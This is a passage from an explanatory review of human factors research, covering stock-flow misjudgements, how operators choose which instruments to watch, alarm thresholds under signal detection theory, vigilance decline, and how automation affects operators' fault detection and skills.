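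A third explanation is that people fail because of how researchers present the task. According to the conference paper *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, most participants solved the problems correctly when they received them verbally. This conflicts with the department store experiments, in which Cronin and colleagues gave 264 students the short version in one of four formats.

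| Format | Knew when the store was fullest | Knew when it was emptiest | Wrong answers about "fullest" that chose the fastest filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% | 44% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% | 16% |
| Table | 54% | 45% | 3% |
| Sentences | 47% | 42% | 6% |

The format clearly changed which mistake people made. In a line graph, the widest gap between the lines is easy to see, and many people chose it. Without a graph, hardly anyone made that mistake, but about as many people still answered wrongly, many of them by saying there was not enough information to tell. Bar graphs may have helped a little, but the difference from line graphs was not significant.

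Putting the same numbers into sentences is therefore not enough. A verbal problem might help more if it described how the stock was changing instead of listing twelve pairs of numbers. Even then, the result would show only that people can reason about accumulation when the wording leads them to it, whereas operators usually have to do it from gauges and graphs.

What people consider good or bad also affects their answers. *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control* (Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues) discusses an experiment by Newell and colleagues about stabilising a growing amount of money. In one version it was a debt, and participants had to reduce spending until it matched earnings. In the other it was savings, and they had to reduce earnings until they matched spending. The two problems were mathematically the same, but people did better with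 the debt. Cutting spending seems like the right thing to do about debt, so people can give the correct answer without understanding how debt accumulates.

### What practice, displays and training change

Almost all the studies in the review of dynamic decision making found that people performed better with practice. But practice may teach them only a setting that suits the system they practised on. An operator who has learned to correct a fifth of the gap will overshoot again if the delay becomes much longer, unless they know why small corrections worked.

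General instruction has helped less. In one experiment described in the review, students who had spent two days learning simulation techniques and facts about social welfare managed a simulated welfare programme no better than untrained students. The exercise with the empty store helped slightly more. After it, 27% of students knew when another store was fullest and 38% knew when it was emptiest, compared with 8% and 16% of a similar group who had not done the exercise. Neither difference was quite statistically significant, and nearly all of the correct answers came from students who had done the exercise correctly. The exercise may have reminded these students of something they already knew, without teaching the others.

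Gonzalez and colleagues similarly found in the wider research that analogies and different ways of presenting the problem had limited success, while interactive simulations seemed more effective. In one experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who tried to stabilise carbon dioxide in a climate simulator had significantly fewer misconceptions than people who worked from a description. Someone who reduces emissions slightly in a simulator can watch the total amount of carbon dioxide continue to rise, which contradicts the correlation heuristic more directly than having an answer marked wrong.

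Organisations can also change the system instead of the operator. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of beer game experiments, suggests sharing stock and sales information along the chain and shortening ordering and shipping delays. Shorter delays should help even people who ignore the supply line, because they have less time to repeat an order before the first one arrives. If the shopkeeper's deliveries took one step instead of three, the same rule would bring the stock to exactly 100.

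*Behavioral Drivers of Supply Chain Instability*, presented by Gamage and colleagues at the 2026 International System Dynamics Conference, adds trust to the explanation. Its simulation combines neglect of the supply line with a customer's trust in the supplier. That trust depends on how reliably the supplier delivers, and it affects how long the customer expects deliveries to take. A customer who doubts that an order will arrive on time has some reason to count only part of it. If this is why people order too much, reliable deliveries would help more than training.

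Sterman's data suggest that mistrust is not the main reason. The factory players had a fixed delay and no supplier who could let them down, yet their average β was 0.25, the lowest of the four positions. They could also see the beer they were brewing, which was represented by pennies on the board. Such players may need more than a display of what is on the way. A predictive display, or a simpler gauge that subtracts the supply line from the shortfall, would do the step they left out.

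## Deciding where to look and when a deviation is a fault

A better gauge helps only if the operator looks at it, and a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. People have to look directly at an instrument to read it accurately, so they read instruments one at a time. According to Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, the only useful information they get from the edge of their vision is how fast something is changing. Operators therefore have to choose what to look at next and then decide whether the reading calls for action.

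### Choosing what to look at

Between looks at an instrument, an operator can only predict its reading, and the prediction gets less reliable with time. Suppose the reading changes in random steps that add 1 to its variance every minute. The operator knows the value exactly when they look, but their estimate is typically off by 1 after one minute, 2 after four and 3 after nine. If the steps add 4 to the variance every minute, the typical error reaches 2 after only one minute, so the operator needs to look at faster-changing instruments more often.

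In the 1960s John Senders, a human factors researcher, took an exact rule from communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal repeats W times a second (the signal's bandwidth), an observer needs at least 2W samples a second to reconstruct it. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 needs a look every second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 needs a look every ten seconds.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44 × W times a second, which is close to the rule. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, and the corresponding formula was 0.18 + 0.61 × W.

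| Bandwidth of the dial | Looks per second under the rule | Looks per second with six dials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

With six dials, the students looked at the slow ones too often and the fast ones not often enough. The bandwidths added up to 1.2 in both set-ups, so the rule required 2.4 looks a second in both, but the fitted formulas give about 3.1 with four dials and only 1.8 with six. Senders suspected that the students forgot where the slow pointers were and had to check them again. Another suggestion is that people can read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks they need, but that should apply to four dials as much as to six.

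Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and an eye tracker, and got almost the same result as Senders. They also found two influences that the rule leaves out. The number of looks rose with bandwidth more than twice as steeply when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen as when they were at the outer edges, where looking took more effort. The students were also two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away.

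How do people know that a pointer is worth looking at before they look at it? In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 students do the task both normally and with everything hidden except a circle around the point they were looking at. With the restricted view, the number of looks hardly depended on bandwidth (the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095), and the students caught 31% of the crossings, compared with 47% normally.

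Movement catching the eye therefore explained much of what looked like knowledge of the dials. It probably didn't explain all of it, because even with the screen hidden, the students shifted some attention to the faster dials over the course of a minute. Senders's students also had many hours of practice. Moray reports that beginners may go round the dials clockwise, and that their looks come to match the rule as they learn how each dial behaves. In slow industrial processes, a gauge may move too slowly to catch anyone's eye, so operators have to remember to check it.

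Looking also has a cost, since an operator who is reading one gauge isn't reading another. Moray describes work by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan on the best interval between looks when each one has a price. In a simple version, a look costs k, and uncertainty costs c times the variance of the operator's estimate per minute. If the variance grows by q each minute after a look, an operator who looks every T minutes pays on average

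k / T + c × q × T / 2

per minute. The best interval is the square root of 2k / (c × q). If k is 8 and both c and q are 1, the operator should look every four minutes. If the variance grows four times as fast, they should look every two minutes. Making uncertainty four times as costly has exactly the same effect, so a slow but important instrument can deserve as many looks as a fast but unimportant one.

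Carbonell, whose model Eisma and colleagues summarise, treated instruments as customers in a queue. The operator should look next at the one with the highest risk, which is the probability that it has passed its limit multiplied by the loss from missing this. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a boiler's pressure is too high, and missing this would mean a loss of 100. There is also a 20% chance that a tank is too full, and missing that would mean a loss of 5. The risks are 2 and 1, so the operator should check the boiler. While the operator does this, the probability that each of the other instruments has passed its limit keeps rising.

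The best-known later model, SEEV, combines four influences. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates pilots:

attraction of an area = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

The small letters are weights. Salience is how much something stands out, as a flashing light does, and effort depends on how far the eyes have to move. Expectancy is how often the pilot expects new information from a place. An altimeter whose reading falls at a constant rate during a descent has an expectancy of zero, because the pilot can predict it without looking. To get a place's value, the importance of each of the pilot's tasks is multiplied by the place's relevance to that task, and the results are added. Suppose avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding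 speed and heading 0.2. If the front window's relevance to these tasks is 0.6 and 0.1, its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display, which matters only for the second task, has a value of 0.08.

Johannsen and Rouse complained in *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems* that researchers had tested early models of attention only in well-structured tasks. SEEV has done better in this respect. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that the model accounted for over 90% of the variation in where pilots looked in three studies of small aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

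However, pilots who divide their attention sensibly on average can still miss an important event. Wickens and colleagues combined 25 flight simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events. They missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already had one. More of the studies of first surprises used a display that shows the flight path as a highway in the sky, which may explain part of this difference because it draws pilots' eyes into the cockpit. An earlier surprise made no difference to how often pilots missed events inside the cockpit.

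### Setting the threshold for an alarm

After taking a reading, the operator has to decide whether it is abnormal enough to act on. Signal detection theory describes this decision with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart normal and faulty readings are on average, divided by their standard deviation. The threshold, or criterion, is the reading above which the operator (or an automatic alarm) calls a fault. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Only higher sensitivity makes it possible to catch more faults without causing more false alarms, or to reduce false alarms without missing more faults.

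Suppose that a fault is present in 1% of checks, and that an alarm catches 90% of faults but also goes off in 5% of normal checks. In 10,000 checks, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checks with a fault | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 normal checks | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. The alarm is quite good at telling faults from normal readings, but most of its alarms are false because normal readings are 99 times as common as faults. If it checked the system once a minute, an operator would get about 24 false alarms and four real ones in an eight-hour shift.

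This doesn't mean that the threshold is too low, because a missed fault may cost far more than a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should call a fault when

(chance of this reading with a fault / chance of this reading without one) > (normal checks / checks with a fault) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If normal and faulty readings both follow bell curves of the same width, d′ in the example is 2.9, and the threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the normal average. A reading at that point is 1.7 times as likely with a fault as without one. The right-hand side of the rule is also 1.7 if a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm, since 99 / 58 = 1.7. If a miss is more or less bad than that, the threshold should move.

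| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold (standard deviations above normal) | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 normal checks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 75 | 122 | 38% |
| 58 | 1.6 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 99 | 2,480 | 4% |

An alarm that is wrong 96% of the time can therefore have the right threshold. However, the calculation assumes that somebody investigates every alarm. If operators respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring some of the real ones, a low threshold will catch fewer faults than the table suggests. A threshold that is right for one alarm may be wrong for a control room with hundreds of them. Moray points out that when many warnings go off together, the operator still has to work out what is causing them.

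### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Operators can raise their sensitivity (d′) to faults by comparing each reading with what they expected instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose a reactor's temperature varies with its workload, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and a fault would add another 10 degrees. If the operator judges by temperature alone, d′ is 1, and a threshold that allows 5% false alarms will catch only 26% of faults. If the operator can predict the effect of workload well enough to reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 3 degrees, d′ rises to 3.3, and a threshold with the same false alarm rate will catch 95% of faults.

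A prediction can show that an on-target reading is a sign of trouble. Suppose the sugar factory has just produced 9,000 tons, and the operator cuts the workforce to 600. The rule predicts an output of 2 × 6 − 9 = 3 thousand tons, give or take 1 thousand. If the factory produces 9,000 tons again, it has hit the target, but something must be wrong with the factory or the gauge. An operator who wrongly believed that production hardly changes from one trial to the next would expect about 9,000 tons, so they would miss this problem and would mistake a normal output of 3,000 tons for a fault.

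Even a large, real deviation may not need any action. Moray defines a failure as a lasting change that will keep the output outside its acceptable range for so long that the system can't recover without help. The operator therefore has to predict what the system will do next as well as explain what it has just done. Another reading can help distinguish a lasting change from noise. Knowing how the parts affect each other also helps, because a fault in one part may necessarily affect other gauges, which the operator can check.

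### The misread reactor at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misjudged the state of a reactor because they lacked a correct internal model of it. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes the accident. A pump failed and the reactor shut itself down, as it should have. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, letting coolant escape. Nothing in the control room showed that the valve was stuck.

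There was also no instrument for the level of coolant in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded there was enough. While they believed this, several of their actions made the problem worse, and part of the core melted. Hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues write that the operators could not take in so much information, so they concentrated on several wrong hypotheses and ignored some of the information that didn't fit them.

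Watching the pressurizer gauge more closely would not have helped the operators, because their mistake was in what they inferred from it. They needed to combine its reading with the evidence they were setting aside. Signal detection theory shows why this is hard to do when operators judge alarms one at a time. Suppose an operator is 99% sure that a core has enough coolant, and each warning has a 90% chance of appearing if there is too little coolant and a 5% chance if there is enough.

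| Independent warnings so far | Chance that the core is short of coolant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 98% |

An operator is right to dismiss the first warning as probably false. But if they then go back to being 99% sure that nothing is wrong, they will dismiss the second and third warnings for the same reason, and will never put the chance of a fault above 15%. Warnings only count separately if they are independent, so three alarms set off by one broken sensor count as one.

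Moray's review of research on judgment suggests that people are prone to this mistake. They give too much weight to early evidence, are reluctant to change their minds and consider too few explanations. At Three Mile Island the number of alarms probably made this worse, because the operators didn't have time to work through the alternatives. The account doesn't include which readings they dismissed or their reasons for doing so, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to a wrong internal model and how much to overload.

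### Watching for a long time

Operators spend most of their time watching a system in which nothing is wrong, and they quickly get worse at noticing rare events. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem in radar operators during the Second World War, had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that detections had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

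In a later experiment, people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, they missed more double steps and took longer to respond to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. More recently, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that periodic feedback also made the decline smaller.

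Researchers still disagree about what declines when an observer starts to detect fewer faults. Several different changes could reduce detections by the same amount. For example, if an observer at first catches 90% of faults, with false alarms in 5% of normal checks, and later catches only 75% of faults, the drop in detections alone isn't enough to identify which change occurred.

| What has changed | Faults caught | False alarms in 1,000 normal checks |
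|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 50 |
| The threshold has risen | 75% | 12 |
| Sensitivity has fallen | 75% | 50 |
| The observer isn't attending to one check in six | 75% | 42 |

A higher threshold sharply reduces false alarms, so it should be easy to recognise unless false alarms were already rare, as they are in many vigilance experiments. Lower sensitivity is much harder to tell from lapses of attention. The usual formulas, applied to the last row, would give a lower sensitivity and a slightly higher threshold, although neither had changed on the checks that the observer attended to. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion.

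Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers raise their threshold or lose sensitivity. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers raise their threshold, although detections didn't decline in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, even when people had to choose between alternatives, which makes the threshold irrelevant. Their observers responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less, so some researchers proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly. But in 1965 Broadbent and Gregory found no fall in sensitivity with a flash every 3.5 seconds. When Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence, more than ten studies showed no loss of sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss in several more studies with their own task, in which the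 signal was a brief pause in a moving clock hand.

Recent evidence gives even less support for a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in the threshold, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

A rising threshold may be reasonable. In one experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six, and the share of rows that contained one ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people reported more of them and made more false alarms. According to the rule for setting thresholds, someone who begins a watch expecting frequent faults and finds hardly any should require stronger evidence. They will then miss more faults without any failure of attention.

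The lapses need a different explanation, and researchers disagree about whether it is exhaustion or boredom. *Overload* theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell more when the task needed both spatial and verbal working memory than when it needed only one. *Underload* theories hold that the task demands so little that people respond automatically or start thinking about something else. In two studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues discuss, making people more motivated or interested reduced both their mind wandering and the decline in their performance.

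The effects of feedback and of a telephone call are hard to explain by exhaustion alone, since neither provides any rest. But the working memory results are just as hard to explain by boredom, because the harder task should have been less boring. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline, and the two kinds of evidence come from tasks with very different demands. Boredom seems the more likely problem for an operator with little to do. For one who has to keep many changing values in mind, shorter watches may help more than a more interesting job.

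None of these experiments reproduces the rarity of real faults. The classic studies that Klein and Feltmate compare had about 30 signals an hour, while an operator may work for months without seeing a serious fault. The observers in those studies only watched, whereas someone working the controls may notice a fault from the way the system responds. The simulator studies come closer to real conditions, because the pilots were flying the aircraft and many had no reason to expect a failure. They still missed about a third of the events, though they had no long watch to tire or bore them.

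## What happens to prediction and monitoring when automation does the controlling

Many operators now spend little time at the controls. An autopilot or a plant's computer takes the readings and makes the adjustments, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. It spares operators a lot of routine work but also takes away much of what they used to learn from.

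An operator who opens a valve knows when and how far they opened it, so they can predict the result and learn from any error in the prediction. A supervisor who doesn't know what the automation has just done can make only a vague prediction, which almost any reading will fit. The supervisor also gets no practice in choosing actions. A display of the automation's actions would help, but only if those actions vary enough to learn from.

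Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, and an automatic valve replaces whatever leaks out. The valve has five notches, each adding 2 litres an hour. The leak rate rises by 1 litre an hour every hour.

| Hour | Leak (litres an hour) | Valve setting | Level (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
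| 11 | 11 | 5 | 99 |
| 12 | 12 | 5 | 97 |
| 13 | 13 | 5 | 94 |

An automatic controller can keep the level in a leaking tank steady by opening the inlet valve wider as the leak grows. The level might stay steady for ten hours and start to fall only once the valve is fully open, when the leak is already serious. Someone filling the tank by hand would have had to open the valve wider every hour, and would probably have wondered why. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can camouflage failures in this way, and recommended that the automation also monitor unusual movements of the variables.

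### Detecting faults at the controls and by watching

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, give reasons why either controlling a system or watching it could make faults easier to detect. People at the controls know their own inputs, which should give them a more precise internal model, and they can feel their hands working differently when the system changes. People who watch have less work. They may also see a fault more clearly, because a person at the controls who adapts to a fault removes the error it would otherwise cause on the screen.

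In the experiment, five students in flight training had to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watch an autopilot do it. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that it tracked about as accurately as each student. Normally the control stick mainly set the cursor's speed. After a simulated failure it mainly set the cursor's acceleration, which made steering much harder. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the failure. If they didn't, the controls began to return to normal after six seconds. In some trials they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand. Each student faced about 30 failures in each condition. The table shows averages across the five students.

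| | Controlling | Watching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, no second task | 48% | 69% |
| Failures detected, easier second task | 40% | 64% |
| Failures detected, harder second task | 35% | 52% |
| False alarms per six-second interval, no second task | 12% | 14% |

The students detected failures considerably faster when they were controlling than when they were watching. Wickens and Kessel concluded that controlling was better overall and only slightly less accurate, using a measure that accounts for both hits and false alarms. But the students missed about half of the failures while controlling and less than a third while watching. The averages in the first and last rows give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 for controlling and 1.6 for watching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people at the controls notice faults sooner, but not that they notice more of them.

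The follow-up produced a clearer advantage. In the first experiment the same students had done both tasks, so anything they learned by controlling could also have helped them watch. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model* (1978), used separate groups of students. They combined speed and accuracy in one score:

score = 10 × accuracy − detection time in seconds

Accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Someone with an accuracy of 0.9 who took 3 seconds would score 6. This time the controllers were faster and more accurate than the watchers, and their lead was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did about as well as before, so the lead grew because the controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students who had alternated between the two tasks relied too much on the screen when they were controlling.

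After three days, some of the students switched tasks. Those who had controlled first were better at watching than those who had watched from the start. A third group watched for all six days and didn't improve in the second half, so general familiarity with the experiment probably doesn't explain the benefit. Students who switched from watching to controlling gained at most a small advantage from their earlier practice, and it disappeared after a day. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, also reported, in 18 people, that skill transferred better from controlling to watching than the reverse.

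### Extra cues or a better internal model

Wickens and Kessel at first favoured the explanation that controllers get extra cues from their hands. After a failure, the students began to move the stick faster, usually before they reported anything. Many of the controllers' detections also came early, as if they had felt the change before the error on the screen became obvious. But the speed of their stick movements only weakly predicted how quickly they detected a failure (a partial correlation of −0.17).

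*Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on detecting failures, describes a further experiment in which Kessel and Wickens tested the cues more directly by comparing a stick that resisted movement with one that moved freely. If people relied on the force they felt, the free stick should have made them worse at detecting failures, but it didn't. They could still feel the position and speed of their hands, so the test removed only some of the cues. In another experiment by Kessel and Wickens, mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures, while a second steering task made controllers worse. This suggests that the two groups used different information.

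The students who switched from controlling to watching provide the best evidence for the internal model. Controllers may also use cues from the stick in their hands, but these students no longer had those cues, so their advantage must have come from something they had learned. The main weakness of this evidence is that each group had only about six people.

Other experiments found that people detected failures better when they were watching than when they were controlling. Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft while controlling its sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither. According to Gawron, the pilots detected failures more slowly in whatever they were controlling by hand, and those were the only failures they missed.

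The results probably conflict largely because the studies used different kinds of fault. In the simple system from earlier, change = b × input + drift, the failure Wickens and Kessel studied resembled a change in b, the effect of the controls. That is hard to recognise without knowing the inputs. The failures Ephrath studied pushed the aircraft gradually off course, more like a change in drift. A pilot watching the course can see this happen, but one who is flying may correct it without realising that anything is wrong. Wickens and Kessel gave a similar explanation, noting that Ephrath's pilots did not have to change how they flew. Workload may also matter. Gawron cites William Rouse's suggestion that controlling helps only if it provides useful cues and leaves the operator enough attention to use them.

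Some faults are hard to detect by watching because they cause little visible change. In an earlier study, pilots supervising an autopilot during landing missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course.

### Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation*

Kessel and Wickens's results support part of a broader argument that Bainbridge made about industrial plants and aircraft. In Bainbridge's view, designers see operators as unreliable and want to remove them, but designers' own mistakes can also cause operating problems. Designers also leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often without considering how to support the operators in doing them. Those tasks are usually to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

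Operators take over from automation when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has stopped them from practising. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After months of watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

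Their knowledge fades as well. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never have acquired those skills. Even an expert needs to know the current state of the process before acting. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

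Monitoring, the operator's other job, is no easier. People can't watch for rare events for long without missing some, so a plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since they can copy numbers without thinking about them. More fundamentally, designers often install a computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

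Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. Her argument is strongest for systems that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended making it automatic, so that operators don't have to take over suddenly. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly skills fade and how often people fail to recover from a fault, because the argument doesn't establish either.

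### Situation awareness and complacency

People who supervise automation can lose situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller might see two aircraft at the same altitude, understand that their paths cross and work out that they will come too close in four minutes. Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking participants about its current and future state.

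In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions for a car at five levels of computer assistance, ranging from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked manually. They had perceived the basic information about as well but understood it less. The intermediate levels caused less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was probably responsible, because people who only received decisions did less with the information in front of them.

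This is often called the out-of-the-loop problem. Misunderstanding what the automation is doing can make it worse. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, describes "automation surprises", in which a system does something its operator doesn't expect, and links them to fatal crashes. For example, a pilot who thinks the autopilot will level off at a certain altitude may not react until the aircraft has passed it.

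People may also stop checking automation because it has worked well. Gawron describes an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues in which people steered and managed fuel by hand. They also either monitored an engine themselves or supervised automation that monitored it. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring, but less than 40% when the automation did. Pilots did somewhat better with the automation but detected less than 60%. In another experiment, people detected fewer of the automation's failures when the automation was more reliable.

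Researchers call this complacency, but some reduction in checking is sensible. If automation becomes ten times as reliable, its risk in Carbonell's model of attention falls to a tenth, so the operator should spend more time on other instruments. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that people were complacent. To prove it, a researcher would need to work out how often they should have checked and show that they checked less often.

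### Degrees of automation

Automation can take over part of a task and leave the rest to the operator. For someone with diabetes, a device might measure blood sugar, predict its course, recommend a dose or inject the insulin. Researchers call how much of the work a device does its "degree of automation". The degree rises when automation covers a later stage of the task or does more within the same stage.

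In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. A rank correlation of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
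|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

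The trade-off looked sharper when automation moved from providing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that compared these, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure comes from only two experiments. The result for situation awareness is also less independent than it seems, because the analysis counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

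A later, larger experiment supports the main claim. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups the automation missed six of the 30 conflicts, and the students who had only received highlights resolved those six faster.

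Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argue that such results may not apply to skilled operators of complex systems. They had earlier argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't just scale up results from one to the other. They then tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, but their workload and their performance after a failure showed no clear change.

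Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The automation, which guided crews through procedures, kept working throughout, while a valve in the plant failed. Situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what their values were. Wickens and colleagues added that the experiment did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest an out-of-the-loop problem.

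These are good objections to treating the experiment as a refutation. But much automation exists to help when something else breaks, and the nuclear crews are better evidence about that situation than students whose assistant suddenly stops working. Before applying either result, a designer needs to know whether the automation itself or something else is likely to fail.

### Takeovers in cars and loss of skill

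A driver in an automated car may have only a few seconds to take over, and at 108 kilometres an hour the car travels 30 metres each second. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do this. Drivers were slower if they had been using a handheld device or doing another visual task. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if a sound or vibration warned them, or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

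A driver can take the wheel quickly but, without yet understanding why the car has handed over control, steer into another lane. To take over well, drivers need to rebuild their situation awareness as well as react.

It is unclear how much of the decline in people's monitoring under automation comes from having too little to do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed earlier findings about cars that drivers still have to supervise. In some studies, partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, and in others workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also found a marked increase in glances away from the road, so a driver may have enough to do but be attending to something other than the road.

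Evidence about skill loss outside the laboratory is harder to get, because few workplaces measure people's unaided performance before and after automation arrives. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland who had started using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

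This drop of about a fifth is worrying for patients. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of it. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to letting the AI direct their attention, and looked less actively when it was off. The comparison doesn't show which happened, but doctors who had only become less active might recover quickly after a period without AI, whereas a real loss of skill would probably take longer to repair.

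### How well the remedies work

Keeping the operator involved in decisions is the remedy with the most experimental support. Besides the air traffic experiment, Gawron describes one by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults on a ship. With one system, students entered values and worked through the problem interactively, while the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Both systems gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one. When later working without either system, students who had used the interactive one also solved problems in a more structured way.

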